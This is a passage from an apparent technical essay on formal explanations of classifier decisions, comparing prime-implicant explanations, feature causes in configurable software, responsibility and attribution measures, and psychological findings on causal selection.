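Finding explanations by coverage is also harder. Testing whether a set of feature values guarantees the class is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. Testing whether an explanation also has maximal coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty, because it requires ruling out every rival explanation. Finding one explanation for a classifier with n features takes at most n such tests.

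Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose checking only a sample of inputs, which takes polynomial time and works even for a classifier whose internal rule is unknown. Sampling, however, brings back the problem of the empty row. Their example is the rule

(F₁ ∧ F₂) ∨ (F₃ ∧ F₄)

with a sample of six inputs in which F₁ is never true without F₂. F₁ then counts as an explanation on its own. In QCA this would be a parsimonious solution based on a logical remainder. The difference is that anyone who doubts the result can run the classifier on an input with F₁ alone and see it fail.

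Explanations based on a sample can also be inconsistent with each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier for mammals where the explanation for a mouse's class is that it gives milk, and the explanation for an eagle's class is that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations cannot both guarantee their classes. AXps computed over all possible inputs never conflict in this way.

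### Causes in configurable software

Software with many optional features is a case in which the excluded combinations often cannot be run at all. Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *Causality in Configurable Software Systems*, ask which choices of features cause an effect such as a crash or a slow response. A configuration says which features are on and which are off, and it is valid if a corresponding version of the system exists. A partial configuration γ is a *feature cause* of an effect if

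- at least one valid configuration satisfies γ, and every valid configuration that does shows the effect; and
- without any one of its choices, γ would also admit a valid configuration that does not show the effect.

Dubslaff and colleagues were inspired by the Halpern-Pearl definition, but their feature causes amount to prime implicants under constraints. They prove that the feature causes are the prime implicants of "invalid or showing the effect" that are true of at least one configuration with the effect. Apart from that last requirement, these are Gorji and Rubin's prime implicants of κ → f.

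The last requirement matters in the email program described earlier, where the effect is that a message takes a long time to decipher. The program's six features allow 64 configurations. Eight are valid, and four of those show the effect. The 60 configurations that are invalid or show the effect have five prime implicants. Two of these describe only invalid configurations, such as using the Caesar method with encryption switched off. Removing them leaves the three feature causes already mentioned: AES, RSA, and encryption without Caesar.

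A developer could describe when the effect occurs by naming AES and RSA, or by naming only encryption without Caesar. The second description is shorter, and Dubslaff and colleagues call it the *most general* cause because it covers every configuration with the effect. But it is less informative for somebody who wants to know which encryption method is responsible. The same problem arose with the broker's tick, except that here nobody can see what would happen by building a version that has encryption but no encryption method.

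Dubslaff and colleagues want to keep the other causes. They point out that standard methods for minimizing a formula lose causal information, because one cannot recover the full set of causes from the result. Instead, they shorten the list by taking out common factors, as when E ∧ M and E ∧ P become E ∧ (M ∨ P). This step is reversible, so the shorter formula still contains every cause. They also compute the most general causes for those who need only an overview.

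They tested the approach on a range of benchmarks and real systems, including a compiler framework, databases and video encoders. An algorithm that checked the definition directly ran out of time even on small examples. The one based on prime implicants took seconds for most systems, though a system's size did not reliably predict the running time. The experiments on Linux covered almost 17 million valid configurations and took about 6 seconds in total, while those on an aircraft velocity controller with about 2 million took almost 17 hours. The controller had an average of 3,718 feature causes per effect, too many for a person to read.

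A smaller example is a water pump in a mine, with 11 features and 128 valid configurations. Dubslaff and colleagues asked why the pump eventually settles into being permanently on or off, which happens in 28 of the configurations. There were seven feature causes, and the three most general ones combine to

High ∧ Start ∧ (Stop ∨ Low ∨ MethaneAlarm),

where the names stand for parts of the control software. All 28 configurations satisfy this formula.

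For larger systems they relied on *blame*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a feature contributes to an effect on average. In the velocity controller, 21 components can each be triplicated, with a majority vote among the copies, to make the system more reliable. Only 32 of the roughly 2 million configurations met the strictest limit on the probability of failure. Across the limits they tried, the component that computes acceleration had the highest blame or tied for it. The integrator came next under fairly strict limits, but two of the adders had more blame than the integrator under looser ones. An engineer could use these results to decide which components to protect first.

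The method revealed an anomaly in the compression tool Lrzip. Compression levels 7 and 8 of one algorithm appeared in causes of running times above 900 seconds, but level 9 did not, even though higher levels would be expected to take longer. Measured running times confirmed the anomaly, averaging 1,065 seconds at level 7, 1,182 at level 8 and 831 at level 9.

These experiments show that feature causes can often be computed and can point to something worth investigating. They do not test whether the causes match faults that programmers have independently found in the code. Dubslaff and colleagues suggest combining their method with source code analysis to check this.

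*Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* presents an algorithm that filters prime implicants without listing them all. Earlier programs listed every prime implicant and then discarded the irrelevant ones, which is infeasible when the list is exponentially long. The newer algorithm stores the whole set as a decision diagram and filters that instead. For each feature, the diagram records whether a prime implicant mentions it and, if so, whether as present or absent.

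The underlying method, developed by Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre, picks a feature and splits the function into two cases, one where the feature is true and one where it is false. For the railway switch, f reduces to B if A is true and to C if A is false. The prime implicants that do not mention A are those of B ∧ C, the condition under which the train arrives whether A is true or false. The ones with A come from the prime implicants of B that are not also prime implicants of B ∧ C, which gives A ∧ B. The ones with ¬A come from C in the same way, which gives ¬A ∧ C. The method therefore includes the redundant combination B ∧ C in its output, and a program would need a further step to remove it and produce a minimal theory.

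The 2026 algorithm also uses a more general definition of a feature cause, which allows some configurations to be classified neither as having the effect nor as lacking it. A cause must cover at least one configuration with the effect and none without it, and the unclassified configurations are ignored. This is harmless if they are invalid. Configurations that are merely untested, however, are logical remainders, so, as with a parsimonious solution in QCA, one more test may show that a supposedly sufficient choice of features was not enough.

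## Which of several causes should an explanation name?

Suppose eleven people vote between two candidates, a simple majority decides, and one candidate wins 11–0. Any six of the votes guarantee the victory and no five do, so the result has 462 AXps, one for each way to choose six votes from eleven. Each vote is in 252 of them, which makes it a NESS cause but not a but-for cause, since a but-for cause would have to be in all 462. Someone who asks why the candidate won does not want 462 explanations, and the two tests don't help shorten the list because they only classify each vote as a cause or not.

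### Degree of responsibility

Halpern compares this election with one that ends 6–5. Every vote for the winner is a cause in both, but a voter in the 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than one of six who could each have reversed it alone. In 2004 he and Hana Chockler proposed a number to express the difference. If A is a cause of B, its *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (N + 1),

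where N is the smallest number of other changes after which B would depend on A in the but-for sense. If A is not a cause, the degree is 0.

When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before a single vote can decide the election, so N is 5 and each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, N is 0 and each of the six winning votes has a responsibility of 1.

For a classifier with yes-or-no features, the responsibility of a feature is 1 divided by the size of the smallest CXp that contains it. If the smallest CXp containing j has k members, changing the other k − 1 leaves the class the same but makes it depend on j. Fewer changes can't be enough because the changed features together with j always contain a CXp that includes j, as shown earlier for the updated Halpern-Pearl definition. In an 11–0 vote, six votes have to change before the winner loses the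 majority, so every CXp has six members and each vote has responsibility 1/6.

For the man with the job and the house, the CXps are {E} and {M, P}. His job has a responsibility of 1, and his sex and his house each have 1/2. A loan officer who wanted to name the most responsible cause would name the job.

This calculation assumes that we know what happened. Halpern's *degree of blame* is the expected degree of responsibility given what an agent knows, or should have known. In his example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

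### Counting explanations

Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, study another measure of a feature's importance. *Formal feature attribution* is the share of a decision's AXps that contain the feature:

attribution(j) = number of AXps containing j / number of AXps.

Each vote in the 11–0 election gets 252/462, or 6/11. In the 6–5 election, the six winning votes form the only AXp, so each gets 1. For the man with the job and the house, the job gets 1 and the other two features get 1/2 each. All three values equal the features' responsibilities.

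The two measures agree for all eight of the bank's possible applicants. In general, both are 0 when a feature is in no AXp, and both are 1 exactly when it is a but-for cause. Between these extremes, they can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose another lender accepts anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has a job and at least two of three good references. An applicant has a guarantor, a job and all three references. One AXp is the guarantor alone, and the other three each combine the job with two references. Each CXp combines the guarantor with either the job or two references.

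| Feature | Attribution | Size of smallest CXp | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Job | 3/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Each reference | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |

Attribution ranks each reference above the guarantor, and responsibility does the reverse. The guarantor's attribution is low only because the applicant qualifies by the other route in three ways. If the lender instead required five good references out of ten, and the applicant had all ten, there would be 253 AXps and the guarantor's attribution would fall to 1/253. The guarantor would still be enough for the loan on its own, and its responsibility would still be 1/2. But responsibility has a weakness too, since it gives the guarantor and the job the same value although only the guarantor is sufficient alone.

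An applicant who wants to know how easily the loan decision could have come to depend on one feature should look at that feature's responsibility. Attribution is the probability that the feature appears in a randomly chosen AXp, which is less obviously a measure of causal importance.

Attribution is also harder to compute than responsibility. Given a list of all the CXps, one can find a feature's responsibility by looking for the shortest CXp that contains it. Yu and colleagues prove that computing attribution from the same list is #P-hard, which is usually stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness. This holds even if every CXp has only two features. The CXps can then be drawn as the edges of a graph whose points are the features, and the AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every edge. These sets are hard to count.

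One can estimate feature attribution by collecting explanations until a time limit. The program proposes a minimal set of features that contains at least one feature from every AXp found so far, then checks whether changing those features could change the class. If so, the set is a CXp. If not, the remaining features guarantee the class, and the program removes those not needed for the guarantee to get a new AXp.

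For the man with the job and the house, the first proposal is the empty set, and deletion might return the AXp {E, P}. The program next proposes {E}, which is a CXp. It then proposes {P}, but losing only the house would not change the decision, so his job and sex guarantee it, which gives the AXp {E, M}. The last proposal, {M, P}, is the other CXp. Yu and colleagues' improved method switches to a direct search for AXps when the proposals start to yield few new ones.

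### What people want from an explanation

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications and argues that researchers in explainable AI mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Two of its main findings are directly relevant to AXps and CXps.

The first is that explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the *foil*. A CXp supplies a contrast because it identifies changes that would have led to a different class. If there are only two classes, that other class is the foil. With three or more, the usual definition accepts a change to any other class, so a CXp may not answer an applicant who asks why she got a small loan instead of a large one. To answer her, the definition would have to require that the change lead to the large loan. An AXp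 involves no particular foil.

Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very large number. An AXp omits whatever the guarantee doesn't need, but the shortest AXps for the Republican's classification still contain nine votes. This criterion also gives no reason to prefer one AXp to another.

Miller adds that explanations are social, since people adapt them to what they think the listener believes. Miller also argues that statistical generalizations are unsatisfying without a causal explanation behind them. By that standard, "the bank accepts 96 per cent of employed applicants" would be a poor explanation of the decision, even for an applicant the bank accepted.

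### How normality affects the choice

Psychologists call the choice of one cause from several *causal selection*. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, tested how it depends on the rule linking the causes to the outcome and on how normal each cause is. Their participants watched videos in which two balls passed through blockers and knocked a third ball through a gate. One blocker let balls through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In the *conjunctive* version both balls had to get through, and in the *disjunctive* version either was enough. Other participants saw two employees set off a motion detector in an office after their boss had told one of them to stay out. In that case, normality depended on whether an employee obeyed instructions instead of on how often something happened.

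In the first experiment, 154 participants remained after exclusions. When both events were necessary, 89 per cent chose the abnormal one (the unlikely ball or the disobedient employee) as the explanation. When either event was enough, only 32 per cent did. The type of norm made no clear difference.

Neither responsibility nor attribution can reproduce this pattern, because neither depends on how normal the events are. The two events therefore always get equal scores, 1 each in the conjunctive version and 1/2 each in the disjunctive one.

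If people treat loans the same way, their explanations will depend on who else applies. Suppose most applicants are men and few own property. Alice's rejection required both her sex and her lack of property, so people would tend to cite her sex, which is less common among applicants. For the employed man with a house, either his sex or his house was enough for approval once he had a job, so people would tend to cite his sex, which is more common.

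### What listeners infer

Kirfel and colleagues also asked what people learn from someone else's choice of cause. Participants in the first experiment knew the rule and heard which cause a fictional viewer had cited, but not which event was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the cited cause was abnormal, they averaged 85 in the conjunctive version and 41 in the disjunctive one. Since 41 is close to the midpoint, they were much less sure that the cited cause was normal in the disjunctive version than that it was abnormal in the conjunctive one.

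In the second experiment, 143 participants knew which event was abnormal and had to guess the rule. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both events were necessary, they averaged 74 after hearing the abnormal cause and 27 after hearing the normal one. These participants had also chosen causes themselves, citing the abnormal one 87 per cent of the time in the conjunctive version and 33 per cent in the disjunctive one. If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

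0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

that both events were necessary, given that the speaker cited the abnormal cause. This is very close to the average answer. For a normal cause, Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275, but the same calculation gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Participants were therefore less confident in that case than Bayes' rule would imply.

People differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. In this experiment, 80 participants switched from the abnormal cause in the conjunctive version to the normal one in the disjunctive version, but 44 chose the abnormal cause both times. Those who switched also drew the strongest inferences from what others said.

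An explanation can therefore mislead even if the cause it names is real. If a bank told the man that it accepted him because he owned a house, and few applicants did, he might infer that he had needed the house. A deletion program could just as well have named his sex, but he wouldn't know that.

Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, tested whether such inferences help people learn a more complicated rule. In their game, a player draws one ball from each of four urns, A to D, and the chances of a coloured ball are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The player wins if

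(A ∧ D) ∨ C,

where each letter means a coloured ball from that urn. The 298 participants did not know the rule. They saw ten draws with their results and then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws. One group saw only the draws. A second also heard the cause that two models of human judgement ranked highest for each draw, and a third heard other causes that had also played a part.

On average, the second group got 12.8 predictions right, the group without explanations 11.9 and the third group 11.0. The second group's advantage over the group without explanations was less than one correct prediction, and many participants concluded that C decided the game, which is right for 14 of the 16 draws. The third group's result is more important for classifier explanations, because people who heard about genuine but less prominent causes predicted less accurately than people who heard no explanation.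 A method that returns an arbitrary cause may therefore do harm.

Navarre and colleagues built a Bayesian model of an ideal learner, who considers all 65,536 possible rules and estimates how likely a speaker would be to cite each cause under each rule. After the four distinct draws that participants saw, the true rule ranked 14th when explanations cited the selected causes, 67th when there were no explanations, and 952nd on average when explanations cited the other causes. In *Causal explanations and continuous computation*, Konuk (2025) doubts that people reason this way, because it soon becomes too hard as the number of possible causes grows. He suggests an explanation mainly directs the learner's attention to the factors it mentions.

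### Explanations of the form "because A and B"

An AXp usually has several members, but in most experiments on causal selection, participants judge one cause at a time. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas asked about combinations in *Plural causes*. Their game had three urns, and the chances of drawing a coloured ball from them were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. A player won by drawing at least two coloured balls. Participants saw a player, John, draw three coloured balls, then rated statements such as "John won because he drew colored balls from boxes A and B" from 1 to 9. Of 400 people recruited, 356 passed the comprehension checks.

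John's win has three AXps, one for each pair of urns. Each draw is in two of them, so all three draws have an attribution of 2/3 and a responsibility of 1/2. Participants, however, rated the pair of middle and high urns highest, then the low and middle urns, then the low and high urns.

Participants did not seem to average their ratings of the single draws. They rated the low and high urns about equally when asked about each alone, so averaging would have given the low-middle and middle-high pairs about the same rating. Konuk and colleagues conclude that people judge a conjunction as a single candidate cause.

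The favourite pair also has the highest *coverage*, as Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) uses the term. A player wins half of all games, and in 95 per cent of those wins the player has drawn coloured balls from both the middle and high urns. The low and high urns cover 9.5 per cent of the wins, and the low and middle urns cover 5 per cent. Coverage therefore predicts the favourite but ranks the other two pairs in the wrong order.

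One of the models that Konuk and colleagues tested has the same difficulty. In this model, people imagine alternative draws and measure how strongly a cause correlates with winning across them. If the imagined draws simply follow the urns' probabilities, the correlations are 0.95 for the middle-high pair, 0.22 for low-high and 0.16 for low-middle. The full model keeps the imagined draws closer to what happened, but still does not predict the order of the last two pairs.

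This comes close to asking people whether an AXp is a good causal statement, since each pair was an AXp. But participants rated statements about why John won, not a general rule such as "anyone who draws coloured balls from A and B wins", so the results do not show whether people would read such a rule as a causal claim.

How someone writes the rule may also matter. In his dissertation, Konuk reports that when the rule is (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), people prefer explanations that stay on one side of the "or". One such explanation is A ∧ B, which is also a prime implicant. A ∧ C takes a condition from each side and is not a prime implicant. He argues that a rule's logical form affects causal judgements in ways that counterfactual dependence does not capture. If so, people might make different causal judgements about E ∧ (M ∨ P) and (E ∧ M) ∨ (E ∧ P), even though both have the same AXps.

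People also seem to explain failures differently. According to Linglib, a library that formalizes findings from linguistics, people's judgements about losses under this four-part rule partly matched the stronger condition that all four draws had failed. One failure on each side is enough for a loss, so each AXp of such a loss has only two members.

### Explanation as communication

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) argue that the choice of which cause to name should follow from how speakers and listeners reason about each other, not from the definition of an explanation. They require only that "E because C" be true exactly when C is an actual cause of E. Almost any account of actual causation is compatible with this requirement, provided that it counts both causes when an effect is overdetermined, as the NESS test does.

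They begin with a *literal listener*, who has some probability for each possible situation. On hearing a message m, the listener discards every situation in which m is false and rescales the rest:

P(situation | m) ∝ P(situation), if m is true there, and 0 otherwise.

A *pragmatic speaker* chooses a message by considering how the literal listener would interpret it. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker chose that message over the alternatives.

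In their main example, Alice has a tan either because she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or because she went to a tanning salon. Her friend Bob knows this rule but not what she did. If she says "I was just in Rome", he can infer that Rome was sunny, since otherwise the trip would not have caused her tan. The AXp would name both the trip and the sun, but Bob learns just as much from the shorter answer. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the trip alone is not a full explanation, because Bob considers it possible that Alice went to a rainy Rome and got her tan at the salon.

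Harding and colleagues also deny that an explanation must always be minimal. Suppose two flatmates each drank some of Bob's milk, and either alone would have left the carton noticeably emptier. If Bob wants to stop the thefts, the best answer names both flatmates, although each alone is an AXp. A good explanation can also cite something the listener already knows. Suppose someone knows he was late and forgot his friend's birthday, and asks why the friend is cross. If he hears "because you were late", he may infer that forgetting the birthday did not matter.

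Some evidence suggests that speakers consider what listeners don't know. In an experiment with 284 people, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that participants were disproportionately likely to cite causes they had to infer rather than observe, possibly because they wanted to pass on what they had worked out.

The most responsible cause can be the least informative. Suppose an auditor knows a bank's rule and that the bank accepted an applicant, but nothing else about the applicant. Three combinations of features are then possible. The applicant has a job in all three, so the auditor learns nothing from an explanation that names the job, even though having a job is a but-for cause with the highest score on both measures. An explanation that names property ownership rules out one of the three.

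The applicant is in the opposite position, since he knows his own features but not the rule. If the man with the job and the house hears only that his job caused the acceptance, he may infer that a job is enough, which Alice's rejection disproves. {E, P} can mislead him about the house, so the bank would have to give him the complete reason to avoid both mistakes.

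## Does a cause of the prediction tell us about causes in the world?

Suppose a program predicts a storm whenever the barometer reading is low. Write B for a low reading, so that f = B. On a day with a low reading, the only AXp is {B}, and the reading is a cause of the prediction under every test discussed so far. Anyone can confirm this by typing in a higher reading and watching the prediction change. But the low reading doesn't cause the storm. Low air pressure (L) causes both:

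B = L

storm = L

prediction = B.

Pushing the barometer's needle up by hand would change the forecast but would not stop the rain. The AXp depends only on the third equation, so it can't establish whether barometers cause storms. That depends on the other two equations, which are not part of the program.

Similarly, suppose the bank uses f to predict who will repay. Some applicants are accepted because the form lists them as male, but it doesn't follow that being male causes anyone to repay a loan.

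### When do the two kinds of cause coincide?

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions under which changing a feature in a model reveals a cause in the world. For one instance, they define the *model intervention effect* of a feature Xᵢ as

P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′),

where the model supplies the probabilities and x′ stands for the values of the other features. They then average this over a dataset. In the storm program the effect is 1 every day. Their own example is a model that predicts more drownings when ice cream sales rise, although ice cream drowns nobody.

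Their first theorem states that a feature has a non-zero average effect exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that

- a causal graph without cycles generated the data, and the data show exactly the independences that the graph implies (*faithfulness*);
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities exactly;
- there are no unobserved variables; and
- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

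The storm program fails the third condition because air pressure is not a feature. If pressure were a feature and the barometer sometimes stuck, an accurate model would learn that the reading adds nothing once the pressure is known. If the barometer never stuck, the reading would match the pressure on every day in the data, and a model could rely on either one and be equally accurate.

One direction of the theorem seems too strong, because positive and negative effects can cancel. In the earlier example, "flow" occurs when skill and challenge match, so the effects of skill cancel if half of all challenges are high. Suppose also that people have high skill in 80 per cent of the high-challenge cases and 40 per cent of the others. Skill, challenge and flow then all depend on each other, as faithfulness requires, and skill is a direct cause of flow, but its average effect is zero. AXps don't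 have this problem because they involve no averaging, and skill is in every AXp of a classifier that predicts flow by this rule.

Cheng and colleagues also allow for hidden causes. They call an observed effect of a hidden direct cause a *proxy*, and the barometer is one. Proxies also have non-zero effects, and Cheng and colleagues accept them as substitutes for the causes they reflect. Accepting proxies is reasonable for a meteorologist who wants to check that a model relies on something connected with storms, but not for someone who wants to change the outcome.

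A hidden cause can even make a feature affect the prediction when that feature has no connection with the outcome. Suppose the storm model also takes as input whether someone has knocked the barometer out of adjustment. Knocks have nothing to do with storms, but they change how strongly a low reading indicates one, so they affect the prediction. Cheng and colleagues can remove such features by checking whether they are independent of the outcome in the data, though this check doesn't catch every kind of false positive.

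They tested the theorems on data from randomly generated causal graphs. Without hidden variables, the match between direct causes and features with non-zero effects was close to 100 per cent. It was 84 to 99 per cent when each hidden direct cause had an observed cause or proxy, and 69 to 74 per cent when six direct causes were hidden and had neither. The formula they print for this score cannot give less than 100 per cent, so they presumably meant the share of true causes found. False positives would not lower that share.

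A further test used simulated car insurance claims, for which the direct causes of the cost were known: damage to the car, its value, and theft. Two models each predicted the cost with 98.6 per cent accuracy. In the first, the six features with the largest effects all described damage or theft. In the second, accident severity, which was not a direct cause, ranked above theft. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on the direct causes.

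### The factory hooters

Mackie raised the same difficulty for his own theory. At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and soon afterwards workers in London stop work. The pattern is regular, but the Manchester hooters don't cause the London workers to stop.

To see how the hooters become an INUS condition, let T mean that it is five o'clock, Q that someone is testing the hooters, and K that there is a strike in London. The hooters sound (H) and the London workers stop (W) according to

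H = T ∨ Q

W = T ∨ K.

If the hooters sound (H) and nobody is testing them (¬Q), it must be five o'clock, so H ∧ ¬Q is sufficient for the London workers stopping (W). Neither H nor ¬Q is sufficient alone, so H is part of a minimal sufficient condition for W.

Baumgartner and Falk treat their silent alarm as an instance of this problem, and the same answer works here. The only minimal theory of W is T ∨ K. It already covers every case of H ∧ ¬Q, so H ∧ ¬Q is redundant.

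This answer depends on complete data. If nobody ever tests the hooters at five o'clock, (H ∧ ¬Q) ∨ K fits the cases just as well as T ∨ K, and both are minimal theories. If the researcher also didn't record the time, only the formula with the hooters remains.

Missing factors can reverse the direction of causation as well. In Baumgartner and Falk's example of the city with two power plants, the nuclear plant is running exactly when

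(the city has power and the wind farm is idle) or the alarm is silent.

Nothing in this formula is redundant, yet it describes a cause in terms of its effects. Baumgartner and Falk discard it because it follows from the formulas for the power supply and the alarm. But if nobody records the wind, there is no exact formula for the power supply, and they can no longer discard the backward formula. Backward formulas appeared in about 35 per cent of the causal structures that Baumgartner and Falk generated at random.

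Their solution is to keep adding factors. A formula describes causes only if no suitable addition would ever show that part of it is redundant. This may work as a definition of causation, but no researcher can complete the test, because another factor might still overturn the result.

The barometer example shows why extra factors matter. The same observations fit a causal chain, in which pressure moves the barometer and the barometer causes the storm, and a common cause, in which pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Baumgartner and Falk point out that every deterministic causal chain has a common-cause rival of this kind. Telling the two apart requires cases in which something other than pressure moves the needle.

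### Rules that fit by chance

In a small sample, a combination of conditions may also fit the outcome by chance. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson proposed testing QCA by shuffling the values in a dataset at random and seeing whether the method still returns a result. QCA's defenders replied that its normal safeguards would filter out random patterns. Researchers can require high consistency (0.85 is a commonly recommended minimum) and ignore combinations with too few cases.

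A combination of conditions is more likely to look perfectly sufficient by chance when it has fewer cases. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. If the outcome is a coin toss and each combination has one case, the chance that at least one combination looks perfectly sufficient is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or more than 99 per cent. With three cases per combination, it is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66 per cent.

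Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, ran about 2.5 million simulations on random datasets with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions. They counted any result as spurious because the data contained no real relationships. Raising the minimum number of cases per combination by one cut the odds of a spurious result by about half.

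A high consistency threshold was less dependable. When 10 per cent of cases had the outcome, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the estimated probability of a spurious result from 0.5 to 0.2. When 90 per cent of cases had the outcome, raising the threshold slightly increased that probability.

Parsimonious solutions were more vulnerable to spurious results than complex ones. With seven conditions, Gibson and Vann put the probability of a spurious result at 85 per cent for parsimonious solutions and 25 per cent for complex ones, though seven is outside the range they say they simulated. This complicates Baumgartner's view that only parsimonious solutions can be read causally. They may be the right kind of formula for a causal claim, but chance also produces them more easily than complex ones.

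Gibson and Vann then analysed Tea Party rallies in Florida's 67 counties, 19 of which had at least one. With five conditions, a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one case, QCA found three combinations that fitted perfectly. They generated 2,000 random datasets of the same size, with each condition as common as in the real data, and QCA returned a result for 94 per cent of them. When they required at least three cases and a consistency of 0.9, one combination remained: counties that did not vote Republican, with many graduates, a large black population, low unemployment and few Evangelicals. With these stricter settings, QCA returned a result for 6 per cent of random datasets.

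The text calls this last finding significant at the 0.01 level, which doesn't match the 6 per cent. The 6 per cent is also the chance that random data would produce *any* result, not this particular one. Still, the defenders were only partly right. The safeguards work, but the thresholds a researcher needs depend on the data.

An AXp can't be wrong about its classifier by chance, but the classifier may have learned from a small sample. A decision tree fitted to a record of coin tosses has valid AXps, but they are useless for predicting the next toss.

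### What gives a rule its direction?

A rule without exceptions may still not run from cause to effect. "If the barometer is low, there will be a storm" is logically equivalent to "If there will be no storm, the barometer is not low", so the implication alone doesn't show what causes what. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) sets out the conditions a set of rules must meet for "body implies head" to mean "body causes head".

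Their main example is a road beside a field with a sprinkler. A sensor turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny, and it rains whenever it is cloudy:

rain ← cloudy

sprinkler ← not cloudy

wet road ← rain

wet road ← sprinkler.

Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is sunny, but turning the sprinkler on by hand doesn't make it sunny. To work out the effect of turning it on, we delete the rule for the sprinkler and add the fact that it is on. The road is then wet whatever the weather, and the weather doesn't change. This is the same operation as an intervention in a structural model.

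Rückschloß and Weitkämper base the causal reading on several principles. One is that explanations must start from external premises, which the rules themselves do not explain. Suppose a fire in either of two neighbouring houses spreads to the other. Read purely as logic, the rules allow both houses to burn because each fire explains the other, even if nothing started a fire in either house. The principle excludes this case. Two other principles require that an effect follow whenever its causes are present and that nothing happen without a cause.

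A fourth principle is that effects nobody has observed should not influence beliefs about their causes. Rückschloß and Weitkämper describe a farm where pests survive hot weather and infest the field unless the farmer sprays. A farmer who is not ecological sprays if there are pests. If it is hot and the farmer is not ecological, the rules have no stable solution, since pests lead to spraying and spraying removes the pests. The rules therefore imply that it can't be hot on such a farm, which violates the principle because they rule out hot weather based on effects nobody has observed.

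They prove that any set of rules that obeys the fourth principle also obeys a fifth, that interventions affect only what is downstream of them. Stratified programs, which Thapa and Staab study, always obey both.

These five principles make a causal reading coherent but don't guarantee that it is true. A program with the single rule "storm ← low barometer" satisfies all five, with the barometer reading as its external premise, yet a low barometer doesn't cause storms. Whoever writes the rules has to know the direction of causation already. For a classifier this is easy, because the classifier computes its output from its inputs and never the reverse, so the rule "low barometer, therefore *predict* a storm" has the right direction.

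### Features that affect each other

The one-layer model of the bank's program fits the entries on a form, which can change one at a time. To describe the applicants' lives, one might add an equation such as

P = E ∧ S,

where S means that the person saves money. People then own a house exactly when they have a job and save. The form doesn't ask about saving.

The bank's rule, E ∧ (M ∨ P), rejects an unemployed woman without a house. Her AXps are {E} and {M, P}, and her CXps are {E, M} and {E, P}. Changing only the employment entry on her form would not help, because the form would then match Alice's, which the rule also rejects.

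Actually getting a job could have a different result. If she saves, she will buy a house, both entries will change, and f will accept her. In that case, her unemployment is a but-for cause of the rejection. It is also the only cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, since nothing else would get her the loan while she had no job. If she doesn't save, she ends up in Alice's position.

| | Changing the form | Changing her life, if she saves | Changing her life, if she doesn't |
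|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a job alone | reject | accept | reject |
| Result of a house alone | reject | reject | reject |
| Causes of the rejection | {E, M}, {E, P} | {E} | {E, M}, {E, P} |

Two women could therefore submit identical forms and receive identical AXps even though their rejections had different causes in their lives. No analysis of f can distinguish the two cases, because saving is not an input. The CXp {E, P} would also mislead the woman who saves, because it suggests that she has to arrange both a job and a house when she only has to find the job.

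A logical constraint can't replace the equation. Suppose everyone saves, so that the equation becomes P = E. As a constraint, P = E only requires the two features to have the same value. Gorji and Rubin's method then gives two sufficient reasons for accepting an employed owner, the job alone and the house alone. The equation supports only the first, because giving someone a job would lead to a house and a loan, but giving an unemployed person a house would not lead to a job.

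### How much causal knowledge does an explanation need?

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that explainable AI needs causal models throughout. He sorts its questions into three groups: what explains the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why it made a particular decision. He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the true structural causal model of the relevant system, which is the standard that would settle their disagreements.

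Karimi defends this with two theorems: someone who had the true model could answer all the questions, and anyone with a different model would get at least one wrong. The second theorem follows largely from his assumption that for any two different models, some question has different answers. He replies that the result is not a tautology but a *normative ideal*, a target that researchers rarely reach, like the best possible classifier in machine learning. He accepts that finding causal models is as hard as the original problem, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

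Karimi is right that f alone isn't enough to work out whether a job would get the woman a loan. But finding out which entries on her form led to the rejection requires only f, which is already a complete causal model of how the program gets from the form to the decision. Karimi himself separates the model's causal structure from the world's, so the disagreement is mostly about which questions matter.

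Karimi also considers the objection that structural models may not match how people think. People reason about objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, which is hard to express with a fixed list of variables.

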